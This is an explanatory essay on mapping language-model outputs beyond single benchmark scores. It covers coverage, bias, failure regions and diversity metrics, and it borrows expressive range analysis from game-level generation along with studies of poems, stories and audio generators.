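# Mapping what a language model writes: coverage, bias and failure regions that a single score hides

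## What a single score leaves out

A language model is a program that, given a prompt x, assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible reply y. The software around the model generates a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software draws one according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens at each step. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible replies to a given prompt or mix of prompts.

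Someone who asks a language model a question once sees only one of its possible answers, which can be badly misleading. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, and most of the figures were named Elara. Requests to name a Greek god or goddess kept returning Zeus, with only the phrasing varying. A reader who saw just one of these answers would not have noticed the repetition. The paper also cites earlier work in which people refining a prompt stopped after it worked once, or dropped a promising prompt after one failure.

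The distribution also depends on decoding settings, which control how the software turns the model's scores into text. The best known is temperature. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 75% and 25% at T = 1 become 90% and 10% at T = 0.5, and about 63% and 37% at T = 2. At T = 0, the software always picks the more likely token. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens or limit the length of the reply. Changing a setting doesn't always change what matters to the reader, though. The Zeus replies, for example, came from temperatures between 0.1 and 0.9.

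### From the distribution to one number

A benchmark reduces the output distribution to an average. Its makers fix n prompts and a measure s that gives every reply a value, such as 1 for a wrong or unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, or a quality grade out of ten. They draw K replies to each prompt and compute

score = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ s(xᵢ, yᵢₖ),

where yᵢₖ is the k-th reply to prompt xᵢ. This is an aggregate score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats it as an estimate, with the n prompts standing for a much larger population of prompts that nobody has written down.

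Miller also shows that the sampling temperature, T, can change the score of the same trained model. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly on a true/false quiz is spread evenly across the questions, from 1/3 to 1. At T = 1, the expected score is 2/3. At T = 0, the software always picks the likelier answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions, so the score rises to 3/4.

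Averages like these are useful, especially for ranking models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how image classifiers kept their order when researchers moved them from one dataset to another, though their absolute accuracies changed. Language models show a similar consistency. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, one number per model is a fair summary for someone choosing between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise fits a single capability number to each model and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, but notes that a model ahead in coding may be behind in other areas,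 such as interpreting images.

Rankings are less certain near the top. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, re-analyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant. Rankings are also less stable on benchmarks that pool many tasks than they were in the image-classification era. According to the Max Planck essay, adding weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leading models.

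Developers also use averages to track changes between versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, a regression nobody would spot by reading a handful of replies. A number is also necessary for setting thresholds. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a safety test from an industry consortium, has five grades based on the share of replies that violate its rules, and the top grade requires fewer than 0.1%.

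### Two models that both fail 2% of the time

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, 100 on each of ten topics, and draws one reply to each prompt from two models. Both models fail 20 times, a failure rate of 2%. The first fails twice on every topic, while all 20 of the second model's failures are on questions about medication.

Both models pass if the limit is a 3% failure rate. But someone who uses the second model only for questions about medication gets a failure rate of 20%, ten times the overall rate, while someone who never asks about medication gets no failures. The second model's owner could remove every failure the test found by blocking that topic or retraining on it, but no fix that simple would help with the first model. Chance doesn't explain the second model's pattern, because 20 failures scattered at random over ten equal topics would all land in the same topic less than once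 in 10¹⁹ tries.

Ordinary error bars do not distinguish the two models, because the usual formula for the standard error of a rate gives about 0.4 percentage points for both. Miller recommends a correction for questions that come in related groups. With the topics as the groups, the standard error grows to about 1.9 points for the second model and shrinks almost to zero for the first. A careful analyst would see from this that something is uneven, but would not be able to tell that the problem is in medication.

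NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US government's standards institute, gives a real example of two equal averages. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems varied more from question to question and less across repeated attempts at the same question. A tester looking for failures should therefore search for particular hard questions in the table task and draw several answers to each question in the logic task.

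### Features, and three things to look for

In the invented example, topic is a feature, meaning a property that someone can compute or judge for each output. Other features include length, stance and tone, but there is no agreed list of features for text. One researcher whom Reif and colleagues interviewed kept getting stories that had different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and could not decide whether to call them similar. The answer depends on whether one compares the plots or the character names.

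Software can count some features of a text, such as its length, directly. For meaning, a common tool is the embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers that represents a text. A separate model, trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, computes the embeddings, so the distance between two of them can serve as an approximate measure of how much the texts differ in content. Rankings based on these distances can depend on which embedding model is used. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) compared text generators with real writing, and switching the embedding model moved one generator from second place to ninth.

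Testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's outputs, to assess properties such as politeness or factual error. These judges vary in quality. Franca and Tong asked nine people to compare short passages from twelve generators, then checked the judges' rankings against the human one. Nemotron, Nvidia's model, agreed reasonably well with the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but MiniMax-M3 hardly agreed with it at all. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, judges are also biased in their own favour.

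Once a tester has chosen features, they can draw a map showing how many outputs fall in each part of the space those features define. They can then look for three things that the average omits.

Coverage is the share of a stated reference that the model's outputs reach at least once. The reference can be a set of human texts, a list of categories or the cells of a map. Measuring coverage helps find what the model never produces. If the reference is the twelve Olympian gods and every reply is Zeus, coverage is one in twelve.

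Bias means producing some kinds of output more or less often than a stated reference does, or differently for different groups. A model can have full coverage and still be heavily biased. For example, if asked 1,000 times to name one of the twelve Olympians, it might name Zeus 989 times and each of the others once.

A failure region is a set of inputs or outputs where the failure rate is much higher than average. It can be a slice, which is a subset that shares a describable property, or a connected part of the map. In the example above, medication is a failure region, with a failure rate of 20% compared with 2% overall.

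### One story a thousand times

Failures lower the average score, but a lack of variety may not affect it. Suppose an LLM judge grades stories out of ten. A generator that returns the same story, worth an 8, on each of 1,000 requests has the same 8.0 average as one that writes 1,000 different stories, each worth an 8.

Franca and Tong show that a single score can go beyond a tie and favor a repetitive generator over a varied one. Let G(x) be the probability that a generator produces text x, and s(x) any grade that depends on that text alone. The average grade, Σ G(x)s(x), cannot exceed the grade of the best single text. A generator reaches that maximum by producing its top-graded text every time, or by choosing only among texts tied for the top. Any variety that includes a slightly weaker text lowers the score. The same effect appears in trained models. A generator called CoBit-M ranked third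 of twelve in Nemotron's ratings, although its outputs scored 0.545 on a standard measure of shared phrasing, against 0.050 for real text. It ranked last on measures that compare whole collections of text with real writing.

The obvious fix is to report a second number for variety. Researchers have done this for some time with diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) describes the usual pair as generative perplexity for coherence and unigram entropy for diversity.

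Generative perplexity measures how predictable the generated texts are to a second, fixed language model, the scorer. The scorer assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss, so less predictable tokens have higher losses. Generative perplexity is exp(total loss / number of tokens). A value of 15 means that the scorer's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. Researchers treat lower values as better.

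Unigram entropy, or within-text word entropy, measures how varied the vocabulary is within a text. If pₜ is the share of the text's tokens that are t, the entropy is −Σ pₜ log pₜ. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of 0, and a text that uses 231 words equally often has an entropy of about 5.44. Researchers average this over all the outputs. They added it because a text stuck in a loop is easy to predict and so has a low perplexity, but its low entropy reveals the loop.

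But the entropy calculation doesn't compare outputs with one another. In *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for one family of diffusion models, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 512 passages of real web text with a generative perplexity of 15.14 and a mean entropy of 5.443. They then made 512 copies of one passage that was both easy to predict and rich in vocabulary. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.735. Lower perplexity and higher entropy are usually read as better, so the copies scored better than the real texts on both measures.

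### Why three texts are enough

Proposition 4.1 of *Open CDLM* shows that this does not depend on a lucky choice of passage. For any distribution over a finite collection of texts of equal length, another distribution on at most three of those texts has exactly the same generative perplexity and average within-text word entropy.

The reason is geometric. Each text has a loss per token and an entropy, so it is a point in a plane, and the two averages are the centre of gravity of all the points, weighted by how often the generator produces each text. Here is an invented case with four texts:

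| Text | Loss per token | Word entropy | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5.0 | 4/16 | 5/16 |
| B | 4 | 5.0 | 4/16 | 5/16 |
| C | 3 | 6.0 | 4/16 | 6/16 |
| D | 3 | 5.5 | 4/16 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 5.375 | | |

Text D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so its share of the generator's output can be divided among those three in proportions that leave both averages unchanged. The generator then never writes D, but its perplexity is still exp(3), or about 20.

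The same trade works for any number of texts above three. The new shares must add up to 1 and keep the average loss and average entropy fixed. With four or more texts, the shares can always be changed without breaking these three conditions. Jiang and colleagues change them this way until one share reaches zero, then drop that text. They can repeat this until at most three texts remain. Equal length matters to the proof because perplexity then depends on a single average. With unequal lengths, perplexity depends on total loss divided by total length, which the proposition does not cover.

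A larger sample does not help distinguish the original generator from its three-text counterpart. More outputs give more precise estimates of the two averages, but those averages are identical for both generators. A person reading the counterpart's outputs would be certain to see a repeat by the fourth, but averaging text by text discards that evidence.

The proposition establishes only that such a counterpart exists, and a trained model need not behave like one. But milder collapse is just as hard to detect. In another test, on shorter passages, Jiang and colleagues replaced 512 different texts with 64 texts repeated eight times each. Perplexity fell from 25.960 to 25.693 and entropy from 4.275 to 4.273, differences too small to stand out in a results table.

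Adding more averages of the same kind helps little, since by the same argument a generator that repeats only k + 1 texts can match k averages. Comparing outputs with one another does help, either by counting duplicates or, as Jiang and colleagues propose, by computing a distance between whole collections of texts. Another option is to map the sample, as game researchers have done since 2010 in expressive range analysis. However, a map shows variety only in the features chosen for its axes. It records the share of outputs in each cell, so a generator with one text per occupied cell, repeated at the right rate, would produce exactly the same map.

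## How expressive range analysis works on game levels

Many video games use programs called level generators to build their levels. In 2010, researchers usually evaluated a generator by showing a few of its levels, sometimes adding how many it could make or how fast. That year, Smith and Whitehead argued in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* that this was not enough. A generator that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is useless if many of them are effectively identical. Examples show what kinds of levels a generator can make, but not how often it makes each kind or how its output changes when a designer adjusts the settings. The examples may also be unrepresentative. *Evaluating content generators*, a textbook chapter by Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, questions the value of showing five impressive levels if their author ignored 50 others.

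Smith and Whitehead called the style and variety of the levels a generator can produce its expressive range. They proposed four steps for analysing it:

1. Choose features that describe a whole level.
2. Run the generator many times and score every level on those features.
3. Draw a two-dimensional histogram, which is a grid with one feature along each axis. The colour of each cell gives the number of levels in it.
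4. Change the generator's settings, repeat, and compare the plots.

They tried this on Launchpad, their own level generator for platform games, in which the player runs and jumps through a level seen from the side. Launchpad first generates a rhythm of player actions, such as three short hops, then replaces each action with a component that requires it, such as a gap, an enemy or a spring. A model of the player's movement keeps every level playable. The designer can set the type, density and length of the rhythms, the probability of each component, and a line that the level should follow. Launchpad makes many candidate levels, and two tests called critics help it pick the best. One measures how far a level strays from the designer's line, and the other checks its mix of components.

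### Linearity and leniency

Linearity describes how close a level's platforms come to lying on a straight line. Smith and Whitehead fit a line to the midpoints of the platforms by linear regression and take the mean distance from it:

mean distance = (1/n) Σᵢ |hᵢ − ĥᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the height of platform i and ĥᵢ is the height of the fitted line at the same position. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The name is a little confusing, because 0 means highly linear and 1 means highly non-linear. A steady staircase scores 0, just as flat ground does.

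Leniency describes how forgiving a level is. Gaps, enemies and falls have a weight of +1, springs and stompers +0.5, moving platforms −0.5, and jumps with no gap −1. The scale is again the reverse of its name, so harsher levels score higher. Scores for whole levels lie between −1 and 1, which implies that they are averages of these weights. Smith and Whitehead chose the weights by intuition. They avoided calling the feature "difficulty" because difficulty is subjective and depends on the order of the components.

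Here is an invented level with five platforms, one unit apart:

| Platform | Height | Height of fitted line | Distance | Component that follows | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Gap | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Moving platform | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Enemy | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Spring | +0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | None | |
| Mean | | | 0.8 | | 0.5 |

The mean distance is 0.8, which gives a linearity score of 0.2 if the rescaling divides by 4. The leniency score is 0.5, so the level adds one to the count in the cell containing (0.2, 0.5). Any other order of the same four components would also have a leniency of 0.5, even if it were much harder to play.

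### What 10,000 levels revealed

Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels for each plot. With all components equally weighted and all rhythms in use, Launchpad's levels were slightly biased towards harshness and clearly towards linearity. The bias towards harshness was easy to explain, since five of the seven kinds of component in the leniency formula have positive weights.

The second surprised Smith and Whitehead, and it came from a change they made late in Launchpad's development. They thought the early levels lacked the local repetition found in games like *Super Mario World*, so they made Launchpad slightly more likely to reuse a component it had already chosen in that stretch of the level. One jump up to a higher platform then tended to lead to another, and a series of equal steps makes a straight line. They write that without the analysis they would never have realised how far-reaching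 this small change was.

They report no run without the change, which would have tested their explanation directly, but the fourth step gave it some support. Denser rhythms and longer rhythms both led to more linear levels, and both contain more actions and so more chances to repeat a component. Regular rhythms produced the widest variety of levels, while uneven rhythms produced less variety, probably because they leave too little time for some jumps.

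Only about 100 of the 10,000 levels did well on each critic's test. Those that closely followed a straight control line were highly linear, as expected, but those with the right mix of components still varied a good deal in both linearity and leniency. Filtering a generator's output can therefore change its map considerably.

### Why the features should not be settings

Smith and Whitehead wanted features to be emergent, meaning that they arise from how the generator works and are not simply its settings. Shaker and colleagues advise choosing features as far as possible from the settings. If a generator has a difficulty setting and the map has a difficulty axis, the map can only show that the setting works. In *Danesh*, Cook, Gow and colleagues give the example of a setting for how often treasure appears. Counting the treasure in each level would teach the designer little, but measuring how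 close it is to enemies and traps might reveal something unexpected.

By this standard, leniency was the weaker of the two original features. It depends directly on the level's components, and the designer sets their probabilities, so making enemies more common was almost certain to change it. Linearity was better because a level can be nearly straight and still be far from any control line the designer gives Launchpad to follow. One of Smith and Whitehead's examples had a linearity score of 0.1 but missed its control line badly.

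The same applies to a language model's prompt. If the prompt asks for stories under 100 words, a map of story length mostly shows whether the model followed the instruction.

### Empty cells

An empty cell on a map is harder to interpret than a full one, so it helps to distinguish two sets of levels. A generator's generative space contains everything it can make, while the possibility space contains everything that any generator for the same kind of content could make. *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) credits the games researcher Mike Cook with popularising the distinction. The terms are not settled, and *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (Rabii and Cook, 2023) uses "possibility space" for the outputs of a single generator.

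Platform games can have branching paths, but levels that let the player choose a route are outside Launchpad's generative space. Smith and Whitehead knew this from the design of the algorithm, and no plot of linearity against leniency would show it.

Some cells are empty because no level could fill them. For example, on a map of linearity against number of platforms, every two-platform level has a linearity score of 0, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. The rest of the two-platform row is therefore always empty. Other cells are empty because the generator cannot fill them, or fills them too rarely for the sample to include an example.

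*Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2025) tested whether the sparse cells of such a map could be filled. It started with a map of 2,302 short segments of *Super Mario Bros.* levels, plotted by density (the number of tiles that are not background) and difficulty (the number of tiles with enemies or hazards). It then used a generator that can build levels to exact tile counts to target cells with fewer than ten levels. The generator succeeded in 313 of 315 attempts under the loosest of three sets of rules about which tiles may appear near one another. Under the strictest, it succeeded in 177 of 200, and most of the failed attempts ran out of time. The sparse cells were therefore rarely impossible to fill.

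A language model's generative space includes every text within the length limit, unless the temperature is zero or other settings exclude unlikely tokens. If a cell is empty even though some text could fill it, the model rarely produces that kind of text, so it is useful to estimate how often it does.

### More features, more settings, single stages

Other researchers adopted linearity and leniency along with the method, but often changed the formulas. Withington and Tokarchuk found one paper that defined leniency as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies, and another that defined linearity as the number of paths between doors. Such changes make sense for games without deadly gaps or side-on platforms, but as a result, two maps with the same axis labels may not be comparable.

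The original plots show only two features at a time. A generator's levels may vary widely in linearity and leniency but all have the same number of enemies. Summerville's *Expanding Expressive Range* (2018) introduced corner plots, which arrange the histograms for every pair of features in a triangular grid. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five features need ten histograms. Withington and Tokarchuk had over 150 pairs to choose from for Mario levels and proposed criteria for ranking them.

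Even histograms of every pair of features can miss gaps in what a generator makes. For example, a generator might make levels that have either none or exactly two of three yes/no features (water, enemies and treasure), with all four cases equally common. Every pair of features would then fill the four cells of its histogram evenly, although the generator makes only four of the eight possible combinations.

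Danesh, a tool that Cook and colleagues built for the Unity game engine, reduces the work of repeating the analysis for each setting. The user marks the generator, its settings and the features in the code, and Danesh samples 500 outputs by default and plots them. It can also sample ten times as many outputs, each from a random combination of settings. If an area stays empty in this larger plot, the generator may be unable to reach it with any settings. Hovering over a point shows an output with those scores, so a designer can see what is odd about an outlier. Clicking on a point in the random-settings plot loads the settings that produced it, which can mislead because that single output may not be typical of those settings.

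Generative shift analysis deals with generators that work in stages. Hervé, Withington and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis*, studied programs that add a village to an existing *Minecraft* map. They took 13 measurements of what a player can see from each of many locations, both before and after the program ran, because scoring only the finished map would mix up the program's work with the original landscape. They reduced the 13 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measurements that vary most. Each location became a point on a plane, and the distance it moved after the program ran was its generative shift. The researchers ranked locations by this distance to decide which to inspect in the game. Because each axis mixes 13 measurements, it is harder to interpret than linearity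 or leniency.

### Poems and stories

In *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, Boucher, Smith and Telliel classify the existing forms of expressive range analysis, aiming to use it on generative AI. Some researchers had already applied it to poems and stories.

Kreminski, Karth and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces via Expressive Range Coverage Analysis*, mapped erasure poems, which a poet makes by deleting most of the words in an existing text. Their tool, Redactionist, uses 136 grammatical patterns to find short sentences hidden in a paragraph. It found 57,195 possible poems in one paragraph, and the researchers plotted all of them. The features included each poem's length, how common its words are in English, and the number of different letters divided by the total, which roughly measures repeated sounds.

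They then laid 40 poems that people had made with Redactionist over this map. The poems were spread across most of it but tended to fall outside the densest parts, which held the kinds of poem the program could make most often. The evidence is thin, as only four people took part and all of them co-wrote the paper, though they chose the features after writing the poems. The map was also unusually complete, whereas a map of a language model's replies has to rely on a sample because nobody can list them all. None of the features captures what a poem means, so two poems with opposite meanings could share a cell.

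*Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative* (Kybartas, Verbrugge and Lessard, 2020) came closer to measuring meaning, but in simulated stories rather than written ones. In an emergent narrative, the story comes from characters acting on their own wishes in a simulated world. The simulation describes that world as a list of facts with numerical values, such as 1 for true and 0 for false. Each character has several ideal worlds, for example one for personal wishes and one for family duty. The tension between an ideal and the actual world is the sum of the differences between their values, leaving out facts the character doesn't care about. A tension space maps all possible states of the world, and each axis shows their tension with one ideal.

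Suppose a woman's family wants her to marry someone wealthy and religious, and she wants someone who is neither. The four possible kinds of suitor are at distances (0, 2), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0) from the family's ideal and hers. These points form a falling line, so any change that brings a suitor closer to one ideal takes them further from the other. Kybartas and colleagues tested the method on a matchmaking game they had already made. They had deliberately given each of three heroines one pair of clashing ideals and one pair of similar ones, and the maps showed both kinds of pair in the expected places. They chose to map conflict because it is often unclear what would make a story in such a system good.

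### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

A spread-out map shows that outputs differ on the chosen features, but people may not notice or care about the differences. Kate Compton, who worked on the game *Spore*, called this the "ten thousand bowls of oatmeal problem" in a talk reported by the trade publication Game Developer. Every bowl is unique, but that does not make it interesting. Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge (2025), in *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons*, cite Compton's distinction between perceptual differentiation, the feeling that an item differs from the last one, and perceptual uniqueness, the sense that it has its own character. Boris the Brave's *oatmeal spice* (2026), a post for people who write generators, still addresses the problem and suggests making results more interesting by removing content.

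Rabii and Cook offer an explanation of why generators so often produce oatmeal. They define the complexity of an output as the length, in bits, of the shortest program and input that would produce it. Take a generator with code of length L that can make N different outputs, one for each possible input of a fixed length. They prove that the complexity K of its most complex output satisfies

log₂ N ≤ K ≤ L + log₂ N.

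A developer who wants more intricate outputs will eventually have to raise the upper limit, either by writing more code or by increasing N. Writing more code takes time and design knowledge, while increasing N takes little effort because the developer can combine existing parts at random. But each bit of complexity gained by increasing N doubles the number of possible outputs without adding any knowledge of what makes them good. Rabii and Cook argue that this will probably produce many outputs that look alike.

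Whether this undermines a particular map depends on how well its features match what people perceive, and studies disagree about how closely they match. According to *The Right Variety*, Summerville and colleagues found strong correlations between common level features and player experience, while Mariño and colleagues found much weaker ones in a similar study. In *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, Hervé and Salge compared such features with existing human evaluations of generated villages. Withington and Tokarchuk (2022), in *Compressing and Comparing the Generative Spaces of Procedural Content Generators*, cite a significant correlation from that study between the features and perceived differences as support for expressive range analysis. But Salge's later paper with Hervé and Warpefelt says that work comparing common features with player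 experience has found only a few weak correlations. Because the evidence is mixed, a feature that tracked players' impressions in one game needs to be checked again in another. Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems*, also find limited consensus on how to evaluate new level generators.

The *Minecraft* villages also show how a reasonable-looking feature can fail. Researchers computed the entropy of block positions in a map before and after a program added a village. Untouched terrain made up most of the map and dominated the result, but the players' experience depended mostly on the few new houses.

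## Choosing the prompts and the number of samples

Launchpad can make a level from its settings and a random number. A language model also needs a prompt, which largely determines what kind of text it writes. When Boucher and colleagues considered extending expressive range analysis to generative AI, they saw two difficulties. The first is choosing inputs that represent a general-purpose model. Random prompts would mostly return text irrelevant to any particular use, and a prompt for a haiku produces something very different from a prompt for a recipe. The second is finding features that suit such varied output and are practical to apply to large samples. Linearity makes sense for every platform level, but few features are informative about both haiku and recipes.

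Boucher and colleagues classify analyses along five axes: quantitative or qualitative, objective or subjective, automated or manual, focused on the output or on the process that produced it, and whether they consider what the content means. Game researchers have mostly used numerical features that software can compute. Boucher and colleagues suggest that subjective features may be useful for generative AI, but they did not test this on a model.

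### Four ways to choose prompts

A map of a language model's outputs always depends on a mix of prompts. If w(x) is the share of the sample that comes from prompt x, the map estimates the distribution

Σₓ w(x) p(y | x),

so changing the shares changes the map even if the model stays the same.

The simplest choice is a single fixed prompt. The outputs are easy to compare because they all answer the same request, and every sample helps estimate the same distribution. This suits a developer whose application sends one instruction thousands of times. But the map applies only to that prompt, with that model and those settings. A map of replies to "Write a story" doesn't show how the model responds when asked for a story about a shipwreck.

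Paraphrasing a prompt tests whether a map depends on the exact wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' outputs, asks for a description of an alien creature. It repeated the test with five rewordings, drawing ten responses per model for each, to check how far average scores moved and whether the models' ranking changed. A paraphrase can easily add an assumption, as when one of the five also stated that the creature had evolved on its planet.

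Much of the research on paraphrased prompts measures whether answers are correct rather than how varied they are. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), paraphrasing a question can change individual answers even when overall accuracy is stable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the sensitivity to wording came from scoring methods that reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. The differences shrank substantially when an LLM judge graded the answers.

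Small changes in wording can also affect variety while average quality stays about the same. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and sampled each combination of model and prompt 100 times. Four of the prompts made only minor changes to a baseline and scored about the same as it on originality. But one of the four, which banned titles and colons, lowered the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points. The models wrote more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse. Someone who checked only the average score would have missed the loss of variety. A map that combines several paraphrases supports conclusions about a request in general, as long as the paraphrases resemble the ways people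 really ask.

In a designed grid, the tester varies several properties of the prompt systematically. Combining ten topics, five tones and four lengths gives 200 prompts, and comparing their outputs shows which property changes the output. Haase and colleagues crossed models with prompts in this way, so they could divide the variation in their results among its sources. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, and repeated draws from the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas in a reply, the choice of prompt accounted for 4% and repeated draws for 34%. Most of the rest came from differences between models. Extra prompts would therefore be more useful than extra draws for mapping originality, and the reverse holds for the number of ideas.

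A grid usually gives every combination equal weight, however often people ask for it. A failure in 5% of a grid might affect almost no users, or most of them. Conclusions from a grid therefore apply to the combinations its designer chose.

A log of user requests contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, so it is the natural choice for a developer who wants to know what users actually receive. But it contains few examples of rare requests, and real requests differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the output. The resulting map applies to the users and the period that the log covers.

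People without access to a company's logs can use publicly posted requests. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for others to turn into stories. This also gave them human stories to compare with the models'. They kept only stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, so their results apply best to popular prompts for very short fiction.

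### Fifty sounds, a hundred clips each

Morse, Naderi and colleagues (2025) used fixed prompts in *Expressive Range Characterization of Open Text-to-Audio Models*, a study of programs that turn a written prompt into a sound clip. Such a program can produce music, voices, car horns and many other sounds, and features that suit one kind of sound may be meaningless for another. The researchers therefore treated each combination of a model and a fixed prompt as a separate generator with its own expressive range.

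They started with the one-word prompt "thunder" and listened to a few ten-second clips from two models, Stable Audio Open and MMAudio. The most obvious difference was in the thunderclaps, so they measured the time of each clip's loudest moment and the loudness of that moment divided by the clip's average. They then plotted 100 clips from each model. Stable Audio Open usually produced a distinct thunderclap in the first two seconds. MMAudio rarely produced a distinct one, and its thunder came with the sound of rain.

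Next, they tried to extend the analysis to the 50 labels of ESC-50, such as "crying baby" and "can opening". ESC-50 is a collection of 2,000 real recordings, 40 for each label. They added a third model, AudioLDM 2, and generated 100 clips per label from each model, 15,000 in all. The prompt was always "Sound of" followed by the label.

The thunder features were of little use for other sounds. Morse and colleagues plotted them for five labels, taking the first label alphabetically from each of the collection's five categories to avoid picking favourable cases. Only the helicopter plot was informative. Stable Audio Open's helicopters tended to fly past, growing louder and then softer, unlike the other models' helicopters.

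The researchers therefore switched to general features of loudness, pitch and timbre (the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute). They measured each one and its rate of change throughout each clip, then summarised the results in 12 numbers for loudness, 12 for pitch and 156 for timbre. For the plots, they reduced each set to two dimensions with principal component analysis, as Hervé and colleagues had done for *Minecraft* villages. These axes suited every label but were again hard to interpret.

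Morse and colleagues also calculated the total variance of each model's clips across all 50 labels, relative to the variance of the real recordings:

| Source | Loudness | Pitch | Timbre | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.73 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| MMAudio | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

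The clips from all three models varied less than the real recordings in loudness and timbre, but more in pitch. Stable Audio Open's mean of 1.08 is slightly above the level of the real recordings only because its high pitch score outweighs its lower scores for loudness and timbre. The pitch scores leave out clips in which the software found no pitch.

Outputs can have more variance but less coverage, because variance measures how far apart they are, not how many different values they take. For example, if real recordings are spread evenly over pitches 1 to 5, their variance is 2. A model that produces only pitches 1 and 5, equally often, has a variance of 4 but covers just two of the five pitches.

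Outputs can also vary widely without being close to what the tester wants. Stable Audio Open's helicopter clips were diverse but not very close to the real helicopter recordings. Morse and colleagues point out that a model that sometimes produces something other than a dog for the prompt "Sound of dog" would appear to have a wider range, but this wouldn't help someone who wants a variety of barks. The same could happen with a language model that sometimes ignores its prompt. A tester can guard against this by labelling whether each output fits the request before measuring variety.

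### How many draws

If a model produces some kind of output with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, 100 draws miss it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Seeing it at least once with 95% confidence takes 299 draws, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of something that never appeared. If the true rate were above 1%, 300 draws would include at least one case more than 95% of the time. So if 300 draws include no cases, the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n draws with no cases, the limit is about 3/n.

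| Draws | Chance of missing a kind with probability 1% | Upper limit on the rate after zero cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

The ten responses per wording in *AlienBench* may be enough to compare average scores but are far too few to show what a model never writes. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 draws to capture the full width of a distribution and the chance of exceptional responses, which they define as the top 1%. That is optimistic for a single prompt, because a kind of response that occurs 1% of the time would usually not appear in 50 draws. Ruling out failures rarer than about one in a thousand takes thousands of draws, and people looking for such failures have other methods.

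Finding one particular kind of output also takes fewer samples than finding all of them. If K kinds are equally likely, the expected number still unseen after n draws is K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). With 100 kinds and 300 draws, about five would still be missing.

These calculations assume that the tester already knows what to look for. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers, works without a list of possible kinds. It estimates the total probability of everything not yet seen as

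f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n draws. If 200 outputs include 30 kinds that appeared once, the estimate is 30/200, so the next output has about a 15% chance of being something new.

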